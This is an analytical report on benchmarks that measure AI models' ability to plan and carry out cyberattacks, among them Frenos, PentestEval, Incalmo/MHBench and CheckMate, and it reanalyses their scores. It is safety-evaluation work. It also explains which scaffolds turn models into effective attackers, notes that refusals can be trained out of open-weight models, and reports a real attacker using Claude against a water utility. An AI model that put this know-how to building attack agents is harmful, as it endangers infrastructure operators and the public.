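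Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides the study's 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 full plan attempts and 576 simulated runs. All three numbers are divisible by twelve, but only the number of plan attempts is divisible by ten, so Frenos probably ran two of the ten models in two settings each, with 210 plan attempts per setting. The percentages are consistent with this, since the top three scores correspond to 195, 193 and 188 successes out of 210, and the two lowest frontier scores fit 420 attempts each. If so, the best model produced only seven more successful plans than the third best, which is too small a difference to show which plans better.

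However, chance can't explain the gap between the leading three and the other frontier models. One possible explanation is that small differences in skill compound over a long plan. If a plan requires ten correct decisions in a row, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time will complete about 90% of its plans, while one that gets each right 85% of the time will complete only about 20%. The tests of individual decisions could check this, because the weaker frontier models should then have done fairly well on them. Another possible explanation is that the weaker models often refused.

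Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject. Its product, according to the software directory CybersecTools, builds a digital twin (a software copy) of an industrial network and simulates attack paths on it, and the company claims to run more than 154,000 such simulations in 17 minutes. Plant operators have more reason to buy the product if they believe AI can plan attacks on them. This interest doesn't show that the figures are wrong, and the company's work gives it relevant expertise. But nobody outside Frenos can repeat the test on the same models without knowing which ones they were.

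The missing model names are an even bigger problem for anyone studying whether planning ability predicts hacking ability. The Frenos scores range from about 5% to 93%, which is a wide enough spread for a correlation study, but outside researchers can't match any score to the same model's results on hacking tests.

### Who or what judges the plan

Grading attack plans without carrying them out is an established method in research on biological weapons. RAND's *Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* describes an experiment in which several dozen researchers played attackers, working in small teams for seven weeks. Some teams had language models and others had only the internet. A panel of experts then graded how viable each plan was. Most plans fell between problematic and unworkable, and access to a language model made no significant difference to the scores.

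The highest-scoring team consisted entirely of experts in using language models, but its chat logs showed that the plan had come from academic literature and not from the model. If the organisers had looked only at the grade, they might have credited the AI with the team's research. The Frenos design avoids this mistake because the model writes the plan itself, although the researchers provide the facts that go into it.

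Expert panels can spot practical problems that nobody thought to write down as rules, but they are too slow to grade 2,520 plans easily, and their members may disagree. A simulator grades every plan by the same rules with little effort, but those rules are only as good as its builders' knowledge of the equipment. It may pass a plan that would fail in a real plant, or reject one that would work in a way its builders overlooked, and neither error would show up in the score.

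How much a simulator reveals also depends on how much of the plant it models. The simplest kind checks only whether each step of a plan makes the next one possible. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a high-fidelity simulation of a water treatment plant. A plan could pass the simple check but fail in the detailed simulation, for example because the physical process responds too slowly.

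A simulator may also leave out defenders. In *GridStratLLM*, Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026) used two network monitors, which are programs that watch traffic for suspicious activity, to evaluate attack plans from four frontier models. They also recorded more than 24 hours of data, containing 436 attacks, on a testbed that includes physical hardware. Their approach considers whether anyone would notice the attack, which matters in practice. In a simulator without defenders, a plan gets full marks even if it would trigger every alarm.

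### Access and knowledge that the test supplies

A written plan can look complete while relying on access that the attacker doesn't have. In the network of three machines, for example, a plan might connect from B to C before the agent controls B. A validator would reject that plan, but a human grader might miss the mistake.

Yeni Şafak reports that some plans in the Frenos study left out critical steps or assumed privileges that the attacker did not have. These are planning errors, so a good grader should penalise them. Irregular designed CyScenarioBench's scenarios with such errors in mind, using attack trees that record the preconditions and constraints for each step.

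Frenos gave every model some initial access, so its success rates describe only attacks that begin after a break-in, and stricter grading wouldn't change that. The models also chose from actions that the researchers had listed. This was in effect a classical planning problem with industrial vocabulary, so the score, like a Blocksworld score, can't show whether a model could discover a new weakness.

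Information about the target may be the most valuable thing Frenos supplied. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery. Among those, the most important factor was whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it, as did an intruder who destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer. If most attackers fail because they lack this knowledge, a test that supplies the relevant facts skips the hardest part of an attack.

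On the other hand, supplying the facts makes the score a cleaner measure of planning. If every model receives the same facts and the same list of actions, differences between their scores are less likely to come from differences in security knowledge. Withholding this information would make the test more like a real attack, but the score would then also depend on research and technical skill.

### Refusals that look like bad plans

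None of the news accounts of the Frenos study report whether the researchers counted refusals as failed plans, so the lower scores could reflect refusals rather than poor planning. If refusals did count as failures, a model that refused four requests in five and planned perfectly for the rest would score 20%, close to the scores of two of the frontier models.

Yeni Şafak links the difference between commercial and open-weight models to gaps in their safeguards. This is puzzling, because stronger safeguards should make a model refuse more often and produce fewer successful plans, yet the leading commercial models produced the most. Safeguards would better explain why three frontier models scored below the best foreign open-weight model, but only a count of refusals could confirm this.

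Comparing coverage with consistency would give some evidence of whether a model's failures come from refusals or poor planning. A model that plans well but refuses unpredictably should eventually solve most paths, giving it high coverage and low consistency, while a model that can't handle certain paths will fail on them however often it tries. But a model that always refuses requests about, say, water systems would look the same as one that can't plan attacks on them.

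Reporting refusals separately is simpler. Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries* does this for tests that the company Robust Intelligence ran on older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models complied with about 90% of the requests but gave accurate instructions in about 45% of the cases, so refusals can account for only a small part of the failures.

How to score a refusal depends on the purpose of the test. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) treats a model's security knowledge and its willingness to turn that knowledge into real attacks as two parts of one risk assessment. A developer deciding whether to release a model may reasonably find refusals reassuring, at least if users can't easily get around them. In a study of whether planning ability predicts how well models find and exploit weaknesses, refusals are noise, especially for open-weight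 models, because anyone who downloads one can try to train the refusals away and keep the planning ability.

### Comparing plans with attacks

None of the news accounts give separate results for the 576 simulated runs, so we can't compare them with the plan grades. If Frenos used twelve settings, each had 48 runs, and the margin of error on a success rate near 50% would be about 14 percentage points either way. Forty-eight runs would be enough to distinguish a model that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time, but not to separate the three leaders.

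Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that also sells cybersecurity services, went further and let models carry out attacks in an isolated laboratory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives on a network that stood in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The operators told the models which ranges of network addresses to work in but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems, so the models had to discover much of the information that Frenos supplied. The models paused for human approval before anything physical happened.

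This weakens the objection that the Frenos scores depend on supplied information, because at least some frontier models can gather such information themselves. It doesn't remove the objection, because it is unclear whether the two studies used the same models, and meeting eight objectives is not equivalent to a success rate over hundreds of attempts.

The laboratory runs also show that a plan's grade can be too high or too low. One model changed the wrong copy of an operator's display, noticed that nothing had happened, and looked again until it found the right one. In other runs, a controller initially rejected a command and a local setting kept a motor from starting. A plan written in advance could have failed at any of these points, so a good grade from a simulator that did not include them would have been too high. But an agent can succeed by noticing a failure and replanning, so grading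 only its original plan would underestimate the agent.

Thomas, the co-founder and chief technology officer of Frenos, told Sabin that his study had used a relatively simple setup and that a better one could have given the models "more of an edge". This is plausible, particularly if the better setup showed the models why a plan had failed. Such a setup could also change the ranking, since some models may use feedback better than others.

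An attack on a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico suggests how planning help can fall short. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 artifacts from the attack, in which the attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to develop and deploy malicious tools. According to Help Net Security, the AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach, but there was no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. A single case can't show whether the plan or its execution was at fault.

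A proper comparison would give the same named models a graded planning test and an attack to carry out. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* already reports how seven models performed in a simulated attack on an industrial control system. If Frenos named the models it tested, or ran its planning test on those seven, researchers could check whether the models that planned better also got further in the attack.

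## Scoring each stage of an attack separately: PentestEval

A failed attack doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong step or carried out the right one badly. *PentestEval* tests nine language models on each stage of a penetration test separately, so each model has one score for deciding what to attack and another for writing an exploit, the script or command that takes advantage of a weakness. These scores allow a small test of whether models that are better at one task are also better at the other.

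### The stages and their scores

The benchmark contains 346 tasks in 12 scenarios, each built around a vulnerable web application. Two certified penetration testers based the scenarios on real incidents and included one weakness that nobody had published. The benchmark tests only short plans. Its attacks take two to five steps and mostly end with control of a server, which in the network of three machines would be like taking over B from outside without going on to C.

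Fixed tools collect the initial information about each target, and the benchmark does not score that stage. The models do the remaining five.

| Stage | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness gathering | Plans searches for weaknesses the target might have | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Weakness filtering | Discards weaknesses whose conditions the target doesn't meet | Overlap with the experts' list |
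| Attack choice | Gives each remaining weakness a priority from 0 to 4 | Agreement with the experts' priorities |
| Exploit generation | Writes a script or command that uses a given weakness | Share that has the intended effect |
| Exploit revision | Repairs a script or command that doesn't run | Share repaired within five tries |

Overlap is the number of weaknesses on both lists divided by the number on either. For attack choice, the researchers use Spearman's rank correlation,

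*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*N*(*N*² − 1)),

where *N* is the number of weaknesses and *d* is the difference between the model's rank and the experts' rank for each one. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

Three experts independently attacked every scenario to produce the reference answers. A panel of five then retested their solutions, merged them and voted on any conflicts. Because the experts could give several weaknesses the same priority, more than one next move can count as correct.

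Of these stages, attack choice is the closest to planning, because the model has to recognize that exploiting one weakness can give access to another and account for the target's last response. Filtering also involves part of planning, because it checks preconditions. Exploit revision is debugging rather than replanning, since the benchmark checks only that the repaired code runs, not that the attack works.

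The rank correlation is a flawed measure of planning because it covers the whole list, while an attacker acts on the top of it. In one scenario, Qwen-Plus scored 0.976 even though its top choices included only one of the experts' top three. An appendix describes a stricter score that multiplies the correlation by the overlap between the top choices, which lowers this result to 0.325.

### What the models scored

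The average score was 0.25 for attack choice, 0.26 for exploit generation, 0.29 for weakness gathering, 0.55 for filtering and 0.62 for revision. The scores for attack choice and exploit generation can't be used to compare how hard the two stages are, because one score is a correlation and the other is a success rate.

| Model | Attack choice | Exploits that worked | Exploits repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
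| Qwen-Max | 0.34 | 44% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.32 | 40% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.28 | 34% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.28 | 11% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 27% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.26 | 14% | 81% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.25 | 40% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 16% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.07 | 11% | 61% |

Qwen-Max came first and GPT-3.5 Turbo last on both attack choice and exploit generation, though Claude 3.7 tied for last on exploits. The revision percentages correspond to 29 repairs out of 36 for gpt-oss-120b and between 21 and 23 for each of the others, so they hardly rank the models. Refusals explain little of the differences in scores, because the researchers found only six in 648 runs of the exploit stages and reran those.

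The newest of the nine models, gpt-oss-120b, dates from August 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The relationships between the stages may change less with newer models.

The models failed at attack choice and exploit generation for different reasons. When choosing attacks, they tended to judge each weakness by itself and overlook that some had to be exploited before others. GPT-4o, for example, missed that an attacker had to gain access to an account before using a weakness that only logged-in users could reach. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average from 0.25 to 0.31, while telling them the immediate goal of each step raised it to 0.50. So they could often match a weakness to a goal but had trouble ordering the goals, which is a planning failure in the sense used here.

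Exploits usually failed because of details, including two problems that a better plan would not have fixed. Nearly half of the failed samples lacked required settings, and in about a third the model had changed or dropped special characters that the attack needed.

### Whether better choosers write better exploits

*PentestEval* doesn't report how attack choice and exploit generation relate across models. The rank correlation across its nine models, calculated for this report from the published scores, is 0.57. This estimate is moderately strong but imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.90. If the two abilities were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about one time in ten.

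The result also changes a great deal with reasonable choices about the data:

| Calculation (author's own arithmetic) | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 9 | 0.57 |
| Without Claude 3.7 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Exploits written as scripts only | 9 | 0.23 |
| Attack choice with step-by-step reasoning | 9 | 0.33 |
| Attack choice with each step's goal supplied | 9 | 0.39 |

There is a case for leaving out Claude 3.7, because PentestEval capped its answers at 1,024 tokens, much lower than the other models' limits, which may have cut its longer scripts short. Half of its scripts did not run, although it led all the models on gathering and filtering weaknesses.

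Counting only scripts may also be justified, because some command-line results are contradictory. Only 1% of Qwen-Max's commands were free of syntax errors, yet 95% supposedly worked. For Qwen-Plus, 61% were free of syntax errors and 80% supposedly worked. These figures help put both models near the top for exploit generation, and without them most of the correlation disappears.

The ranking on attack choice is also fragile. Five models score between 0.25 and 0.28, and rewording the prompt changed the score by 0.02 for each of the three models the researchers retested. Qwen-Max, which scored highest with the ordinary prompt, fell behind three other models when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

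The table offers no good evidence for the added-value claim either. Without Claude 3.7, the filtering score correlates with exploit generation at 0.73, nearly as strongly as attack choice does. This would be expected if general capability or security knowledge drove all the scores. Attack choice is itself a security test, so even a reliable correlation between it and exploit generation would not show that performance on block or sliding-tile puzzles predicts hacking ability.

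Knowledge may also affect the stages differently. The researchers compared weaknesses published before each model's training cutoff with newer or unpublished ones and found no consistent overall advantage for the older group. In the detailed results, however, all nine models gathered the older weaknesses more accurately but wrote working exploits for them less often. The older weaknesses may simply have been harder to exploit, but a predictor that rewards recall could still predict better exploit writing on the weaknesses where the models did worse.

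### When errors carry over

In the separate tests, each stage starts from the experts' answer to the previous stage. If a model wrongly discards the weakness on machine B during filtering, that weakness is back on the list when the model chooses an attack. In a real run, the weakness would stay off the list, and the model could not recover it at the next stage, however good its judgement. The separate scores therefore measure how well a model performs each stage with good information, but not how often it would have that information.

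To measure whole runs, the researchers connected the five stages in a fixed order and ran GPT-4o through all 12 scenarios three times. They then replaced the output of the early stages with the experts' answers.

| Stages where the experts' answers replaced GPT-4o's | Whole runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Gathering | 50% |
| Gathering and filtering | 53% |
| Gathering, filtering and attack choice | 67% |

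Attack choice added 14 percentage points, less than the 19 from gathering, so knowing what was wrong with the target helped at least as much as knowing what to attack next. *PentestEval* presents attack choice as the source of the largest improvement, but the 67% includes the benefit of the earlier corrections. With 36 runs per version, chance could explain either the 14-point or the 19-point increase alone, though probably not the whole rise from 31% to 67%. The paper's count of scenarios also conflicts with its percentages. It reports seven complete and five partial successes for the last version, which would mean at least 26 successful runs out of 36, or 72%.

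Even with the right choices supplied, about a third of the runs failed, so a correct plan did not make GPT-4o a reliable attacker. Its 67% success rate was still much higher than its 27% on separate exploits, probably because the pipeline writes exploits for every selected weakness and can repair each one up to five times. Separate scores leave out both these extra attempts and the accumulated errors, so they can overstate or understate how well a model would do in a real attack.

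PentestEval also tested existing systems that let the model decide more of the order of steps, again using GPT-4o. PentestGPT, in which the model keeps a tree of tasks and proposes the next one, succeeded in 39% of runs when human experts worked with it and 31% when an agent took their place. Two fully autonomous systems, PentestAgent and VulnBot, succeeded in 3% and 6% of runs, respectively. They often skipped stages or did them superficially, while the fixed pipeline made the model examine all the available evidence. The scaffold therefore did some of the planning in the fixed pipeline. Experiments that replace the planner or the executor test this effect more directly.

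Only GPT-4o went through the whole pipeline, so the results can't show whether models that are better at choosing also complete more attacks. That comparison would be more useful for prediction than comparing choosing with writing exploits, because better planning should help mainly over several steps.

Newer models also fail many attacks because they don't find the weakness, so they never get to plan how to exploit it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, gave agents the correct weakness whenever they failed to find it. On 70 web targets, the agent Hexstrike-AI running Gemini 3 Pro identified the weakness in 54% of cases and exploited it in 61% once it had the right answer. A whole attack requires both steps, so its success rate could be anywhere from 16% to 54%, and would be about a third if the two were independent (author's own arithmetic). A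 test that recorded only the final result would miss the higher rate of exploitation.

Yu and colleagues emphasise a gap between identification, at around 50%, and exploitation, at up to 90%. But the agents had a knowledge base of verified attack examples only for the 90% result. On the same 50 targets, Hexstrike-AI scored 90% on both stages with the knowledge base, and 54% and 66% without it. Most of the gap therefore comes from the added knowledge, which may have improved the scores without making the agent better at planning.

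### Scoring progress within a real run

Evaluators can also run the whole attack and give credit for each intermediate step. *AutoPenBench*, by Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues, sets milestones for 33 tasks, of which an autonomous agent completed 21%. Milestone scores include the effect of earlier errors, but an agent that fails at the start can't show what it could have done later. Because separate stages and milestones measure different things, a study of planning as a predictor would benefit from using both on the same models.

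*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of scoring to compare two versions of PentestGPT on three public practice machines. The older version ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, with a person carrying out its commands but making no decisions. It solved one machine and completed about half the subtasks on the two it never solved. A newer autonomous version running Claude Opus 4.8 solved all three. The model, scaffold, memory and degree of autonomy all changed, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the improvement.

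Their analysis of the failures bears more directly on planning. Lovelace and colleagues gave both versions an extra record of what they had already explored, because such failures are often attributed to agents losing track of earlier findings. Neither version's results improved. In the stalled runs that the researchers could review, the older system generally had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a specific attempt. They suggest that the limit was planning and commitment rather than memory. That fits the failures at attack choice in PentestEval, but an agent may also leave a finding unused because it lacks the security knowledge to recognise what the finding makes possible.

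## Separating the plan from its execution: the Incalmo experiments

The PentestEval researchers corrected a model's early decisions and left it to write the exploits. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, working with the AI developer Anthropic, did roughly the reverse in *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025). They placed a layer of software between the model and the network. The model decides what to do next, such as taking over a particular machine, and the layer turns that decision into commands and runs them. If a model fails with an ordinary command line but succeeds with the layer, its choice of steps was probably not the main reason it failed.

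In the network of three machines, an agent with the layer only has to request a move from A to B and then from B to C. It doesn't need its own method for exploiting the weakness on B, because the layer gives every model the same break-in skills. Any remaining differences between models should therefore come mostly from how they choose and order the steps, which makes the study an experiment on planning. Execution still varies slightly, because the model writes its requests as short pieces of code and sometimes gets the code wrong. Other researchers have done the opposite, adding a planner to a model that carries out the steps itself.

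### What the layer takes over

The model can request five kinds of task from the layer: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges on a machine, searching it for information, and copying data out. It can also query the layer for information. One service records everything the attack has discovered so far, and another uses that record to list possible routes to a given machine. The component that carries out the tasks is called the action planner, a confusing name because its main job is execution.

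The layer does make some choices, however. When the model issues a command to move to a machine, the layer looks up which known weakness could give access and takes a matching exploit from a small library the researchers wrote by hand. When the model issues a command to copy data out, the layer finds a path for the data. These choices are planning on a small scale, so the experiment doesn't leave all of the planning to the model.

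The library's attacks rely on known weaknesses, and Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these networks in mind. Success with the layer therefore shows only that a model can direct existing exploits.

### Results with and without the layer

The researchers built a benchmark called MHBench, which at first had ten simulated networks, each with 25 to 50 machines and no active defenders. Two were modeled on real attacks, the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax and the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Two others followed common company network layouts, and the rest came from earlier research. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI penetration testing, notes that an agent can reach the inner machines only through other machines, as in the three-machine network.

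Singer and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. With the layer, each model had five attempts at each network and 75 minutes per attempt.

With an ordinary command line, no model completed an attack. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved any part of a goal, copying a single file out of one network. With the Incalmo layer, models fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised another four.

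For each network, these totals count the best result from 30 attempts across all models. Singer and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that real attackers can also try repeatedly. But models rarely achieved complete success consistently. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the Colonial Pipeline network in all five attempts and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed the Equifax network in four of five, but the paper presents these as exceptions.

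To measure partial progress, the researchers calculated the share of possible intermediate results each model reached, such as finding a password or gaining control of a server. The highest share on each network ranged from 1% to 30% without the layer and from 48% to 100% with it. On the Equifax network, the same four models rose from 0.8% to more than 99% with the layer.

That jump looks larger than the underlying difference in planning. The Equifax network has 48 databases, and a single web server holds the login details for them. A model that finds those details can repeat the same few requests for every database, or write a loop to do so. The plan is long but mostly repetitive, as with the largest Blocksworld tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used.

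A later version of the paper expands MHBench to 40 networks and compares the two conditions using one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. With the layer, the model captured at least one important machine or piece of data in 37 networks. With a command line and a prompt written with a security expert's help, it did so in three. The difference is too large to be due to chance. But capturing one item is a lenient standard, closer to partial compromise, which models achieved in at least nine networks in the earlier work, than to full compromise, which they achieved in five.

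The later comparison also leaves out OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5, which Singer and colleagues could not test because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks. These models are among the most interesting for a study of planning. The preview version of o1, the first o-series model, had solved nearly all of the ordinary PlanBench puzzles.

### Whether the models could already plan

These results may mean that the models could already plan an attack and lacked only the skill to carry it out. Anthropic leans towards this view, suggesting that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reason strategically once the toolkit handled the lower-level actions. Another possibility is that the toolkit also made planning easier by giving the model a short list of sensible moves.

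The models' failures without the Incalmo layer are consistent with either weak planning or weak execution. Singer and colleagues compared the models' commands on two networks with a correct attack they worked out by hand. Depending on the model and network, 28% to 81% of the commands were irrelevant to any route to the goal, and another 9% to 32% were relevant but written incorrectly. Of the 235 commands that were both relevant and correct, 229 only located machines on the network.

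The many irrelevant commands don't necessarily show bad planning, because the researchers judged relevance with full knowledge of the network. An agent that tries guessing passwords can't know in advance that no password there is guessable. Execution errors can also look like planning errors. If a model sets up a scan incorrectly and the scan reports no weaknesses, looking elsewhere is a reasonable next step, even though it leads away from the goal.

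The researchers also removed parts of the layer to see which ones mattered. These ablations are better evidence because they change what the model has to do.

| What the models could use | Result on the ten networks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary command line | Part of a goal in one network |
| Ready-made small actions, with the record and the list of routes | No part of any goal |
| The five large tasks, without the record or the list of routes | Some full and partial successes |
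| Everything | Five networks fully compromised, four partly |

The second row is the strongest evidence that the models lacked more than the ability to execute a plan. The models had 19 ready-made actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular weakness, which mirrored the ones the full layer uses internally. They no longer had to write the underlying commands, yet all six models failed on every network. They still had to combine small actions into something useful, which partly involves choosing and ordering steps.

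A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that taking over a machine requires five small choices, that a model makes each one correctly 80% of the time, and that every command works. Its chance of taking over three machines in a row is 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%. If the layer combines the five choices into one, which the model still gets right 80% of the time, the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51%. The increase comes from shortening the plan from 15 steps to 3, since the model is no better at planning and the commands work equally well in both cases.

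The restricted set of actions may itself have caused some difficulty. On one network, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the ordinary command line than with the ready-made actions, but only by one file, so this is weak evidence.

The third row gives more support to the view that the models could plan. Without the record and the list of routes, the models had to remember what they had found and work out where to go next, and they still sometimes completed attacks. Each model succeeded at least partly in one to five fewer networks than with the full layer. GPT-4o mini, for example, managed only two partial successes. The paper reports that with the full layer it had at least partial success in every network, but also says elsewhere that no model achieved anything in one of the ten networks.

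Even in this condition, the layer used the record and the routes internally, so it still chose how to enter each machine. The evidence therefore suggests that the models could usually choose the large steps and often keep track of them, but could not organise the small ones.

PentestEval's models had trouble putting goals in order, which seems to conflict with this result, but they faced a different problem. In most of the MHBench networks, the large steps follow much the same sequence: find machines, enter one, search it, and use what is found there to enter the next. The layer's list of five tasks practically suggests that sequence. PentestEval's models had to rank specific weaknesses, some of which were useful only after others, a choice that the layer largely handles in MHBench.

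A useful comparison would be a simple script that uses the same five tasks to scan everything, enter every machine it can reach, search each one and copy out whatever it finds. If the script did as well as the language models, we could learn little about the models' planning from the MHBench results. Singer and colleagues do not appear to have run this comparison. They tested Caldera, MITRE's older attack-simulation program, which has over a thousand actions and several automatic strategies, and it largely failed. But Caldera used its own low-level actions, so its failure doesn't show how a script would perform with the five larger tasks.

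The later version of the paper repeats the ablation that removes large tasks and again finds not even partial success on any network. The researchers compare that setup to the one in MITRE's preliminary OCCULT case study. If the comparison is fair, scores from simulations like CyberLayer may depend heavily on whether the designers offer large or small actions. The ranking of two models could even reverse if one is better at broad strategy and the other at detail.

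Models with the full layer still made some planning mistakes. They often achieved one goal and stopped, although they could have asked the layer for more routes. The one network where every model failed required a scan from outside and then another from inside, because some weaknesses were visible only to neighbouring machines. The best models never made the second scan and went after other targets. The layer also contributed to that failure, because its list of routes couldn't represent such restricted access.

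### Small models with the layer, large models without it

On nine of the ten networks, small models with the layer did better than large models without it. On one network, Claude 3.5 Haiku copied out all 25 files with the layer, while the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet got one file without it. Singer and colleagues conclude that in this setting, a good abstraction, meaning a set of suitably large tasks, matters much more than model size.

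The results support the narrower claim that adding the layer helped more than switching from a small model to a large one. The comparison changes both the model and the layer, so it doesn't show how much size matters when every model has the layer. The reliability figures are more useful for that. With the layer, Haiku and Sonnet each achieved at least partial success in all five attempts on half of the networks, so the larger model wasn't clearly more reliable.

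Without the layer, Sonnet's only sign of success was that single file. Its lead over Haiku, which also lacked the layer, is therefore very weak evidence that general scaling improves attack ability, though Anthropic treats it as an example of this.

If many models do about equally well with the layer, a planning score will have few differences to predict. This may have happened here, since the later paper reports that Incalmo works with a variety of models and that the choice of model isn't critical. A correlation study would need harder networks or a stricter measure, such as the share of attempts that achieve every goal. It would also need a separate planning score for each model, which neither version of the study provides.

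A planning score might still help estimate what a model could do if someone gave it a tool to carry out its plans. Singer and colleagues have released Incalmo's code, so a weak result with ordinary tools doesn't show that a model is harmless. But Incalmo made even small models effective attackers on some networks, which suggests that those attacks needed only modest planning ability. A planning score would then mainly help identify models below some minimum level, which nobody has measured.

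### Newer models with ordinary tools

Models now need the layer less on some of these networks. By January 2026, Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with standard open-source tools. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model succeeded on "a minority of the networks". It succeeded in two of five attempts on the simulated Equifax breach. Without the specialised toolkit, according to Anthropic, it could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks.

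In Anthropic's comparison of individual Equifax runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary tools searched its own machine, decided the environment was too restricted and gave up without scanning the target network. With the layer, it took the data from all 48 databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ordinary tools recognised the vulnerable web software, recalled the flaw the real attackers had used, and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up. It then went through the web server to the databases and copied at least two of the files.

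Anthropic attributes the improvement to security knowledge and skill at writing exploits. If that is the whole explanation, it counts against planning as a predictor, because exploitation improved greatly while planning may have stayed the same. But Anthropic also writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "lacked strategic direction" with ordinary tools, which fits poorly with its suggestion that the model could already reason strategically. The older model quit instead of replanning, and the layer may have hidden that weakness by making failures less common.

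Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the full layer could help separate these explanations. If it did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the layer, most of the improvement with ordinary tools would probably have come from execution. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 don't distinguish between them, because 37 successes out of 40 on a lenient measure leave little room to detect better planning.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an outside group tested later models on MHBench networks, probably with its own scaffold instead of the Incalmo layer. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags in 60-minute sessions and was the only model tested that could sustain an attack. It captured every flag in four small and medium networks, 20 of 30 in a larger company network and 8 of 25 in another. By this report's calculation, it captured none of the 70 flags in the remaining networks.

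The complete successes came on easier versions of the problem. The group's small Equifax network has 6 machines, while the original's databases alone number 48. The 20 flags in the network of 30 machines are better evidence of progress, because none of the six models in the 2025 tests achieved any goal in a comparable company network without the layer. The model might have captured more flags in the largest networks if it had been given more than an hour, so its results there may understate its ability.

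Published results on MHBench appear to stop at Opus 4.6. Stronger models have since completed whole attacks on other networks. CyberScoop reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges. However, nobody appears to have compared the newest models with and without the layer on the same network.

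## Supplying the plan from outside: CheckMate and PentestGPT v2

Two later studies, CheckMate and PentestGPT v2, reversed the Incalmo design. A capable model carried out the attack, and added software helped it choose the steps. If weak planning limits attack agents, an agent with this help should succeed more often than one that plans on its own.

In the network of three machines, the added software might record that A cannot reach C, list taking over B as a possible next step, and direct the agent back to B if the agent moved on to something else. The model would still have to break into B.

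Both studies report higher success with the added planner. But both also gave the model better tools, so only part of the improvement counts as evidence about planning.

### CheckMate and the 20% improvement

CheckMate, the system in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, extends the kind of planning used in Blocksworld. Because the agent can't fully see its targets, CheckMate leaves the results of some actions open, and a language model fills them in after the agent has acted. The planner records known facts and works out which actions are currently possible. The model then picks one, and an agent carries it out.

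The model therefore still does some of the planning. The software stops it from overlooking an option or forgetting a finding, but the model must pick the most promising option, which is close to what PentestEval scores as attack choice.

The researchers compared CheckMate with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their earlier tests, Claude Code had clearly beaten four systems built for penetration testing. The targets were 120 randomly chosen environments from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable applications. The researchers checked by hand how far each attempt got through a list of milestones. CheckMate reached the seventh milestone, a working command line on the target with an ordinary user's privileges, in 88% of its attempts.

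The paper says that CheckMate improves success rates "by over 20%", but not whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. If the 88% is CheckMate's success rate in this comparison, Claude Code succeeded in less than 68% of attempts if the gain is in percentage points, and less than about 73% if it is relative. These figures are close enough that the ambiguity matters little. The paper also doesn't report how many times each system attempted each target. With one attempt each, CheckMate would have succeeded on about 106 targets and Claude Code on at most 82 to 88, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap.

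CheckMate was also cheaper, faster and more consistent. On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, it cost an average of $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes, 53% and 54% less than Claude Code. In a separate test with three attempts per task, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded on all three attempts for only 75% of the tasks. CheckMate failed 12% of its attempts in the main comparison, so the tasks in this test must have been easier for it. They may have been the same 20, in which case Claude Code failed at least once on only five.

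Some of CheckMate's higher success rate could therefore come from greater consistency on targets that Claude Code also breaks into, but only some of the time. The single-attempt figures would overstate the benefit of that consistency to an attacker who can easily retry.

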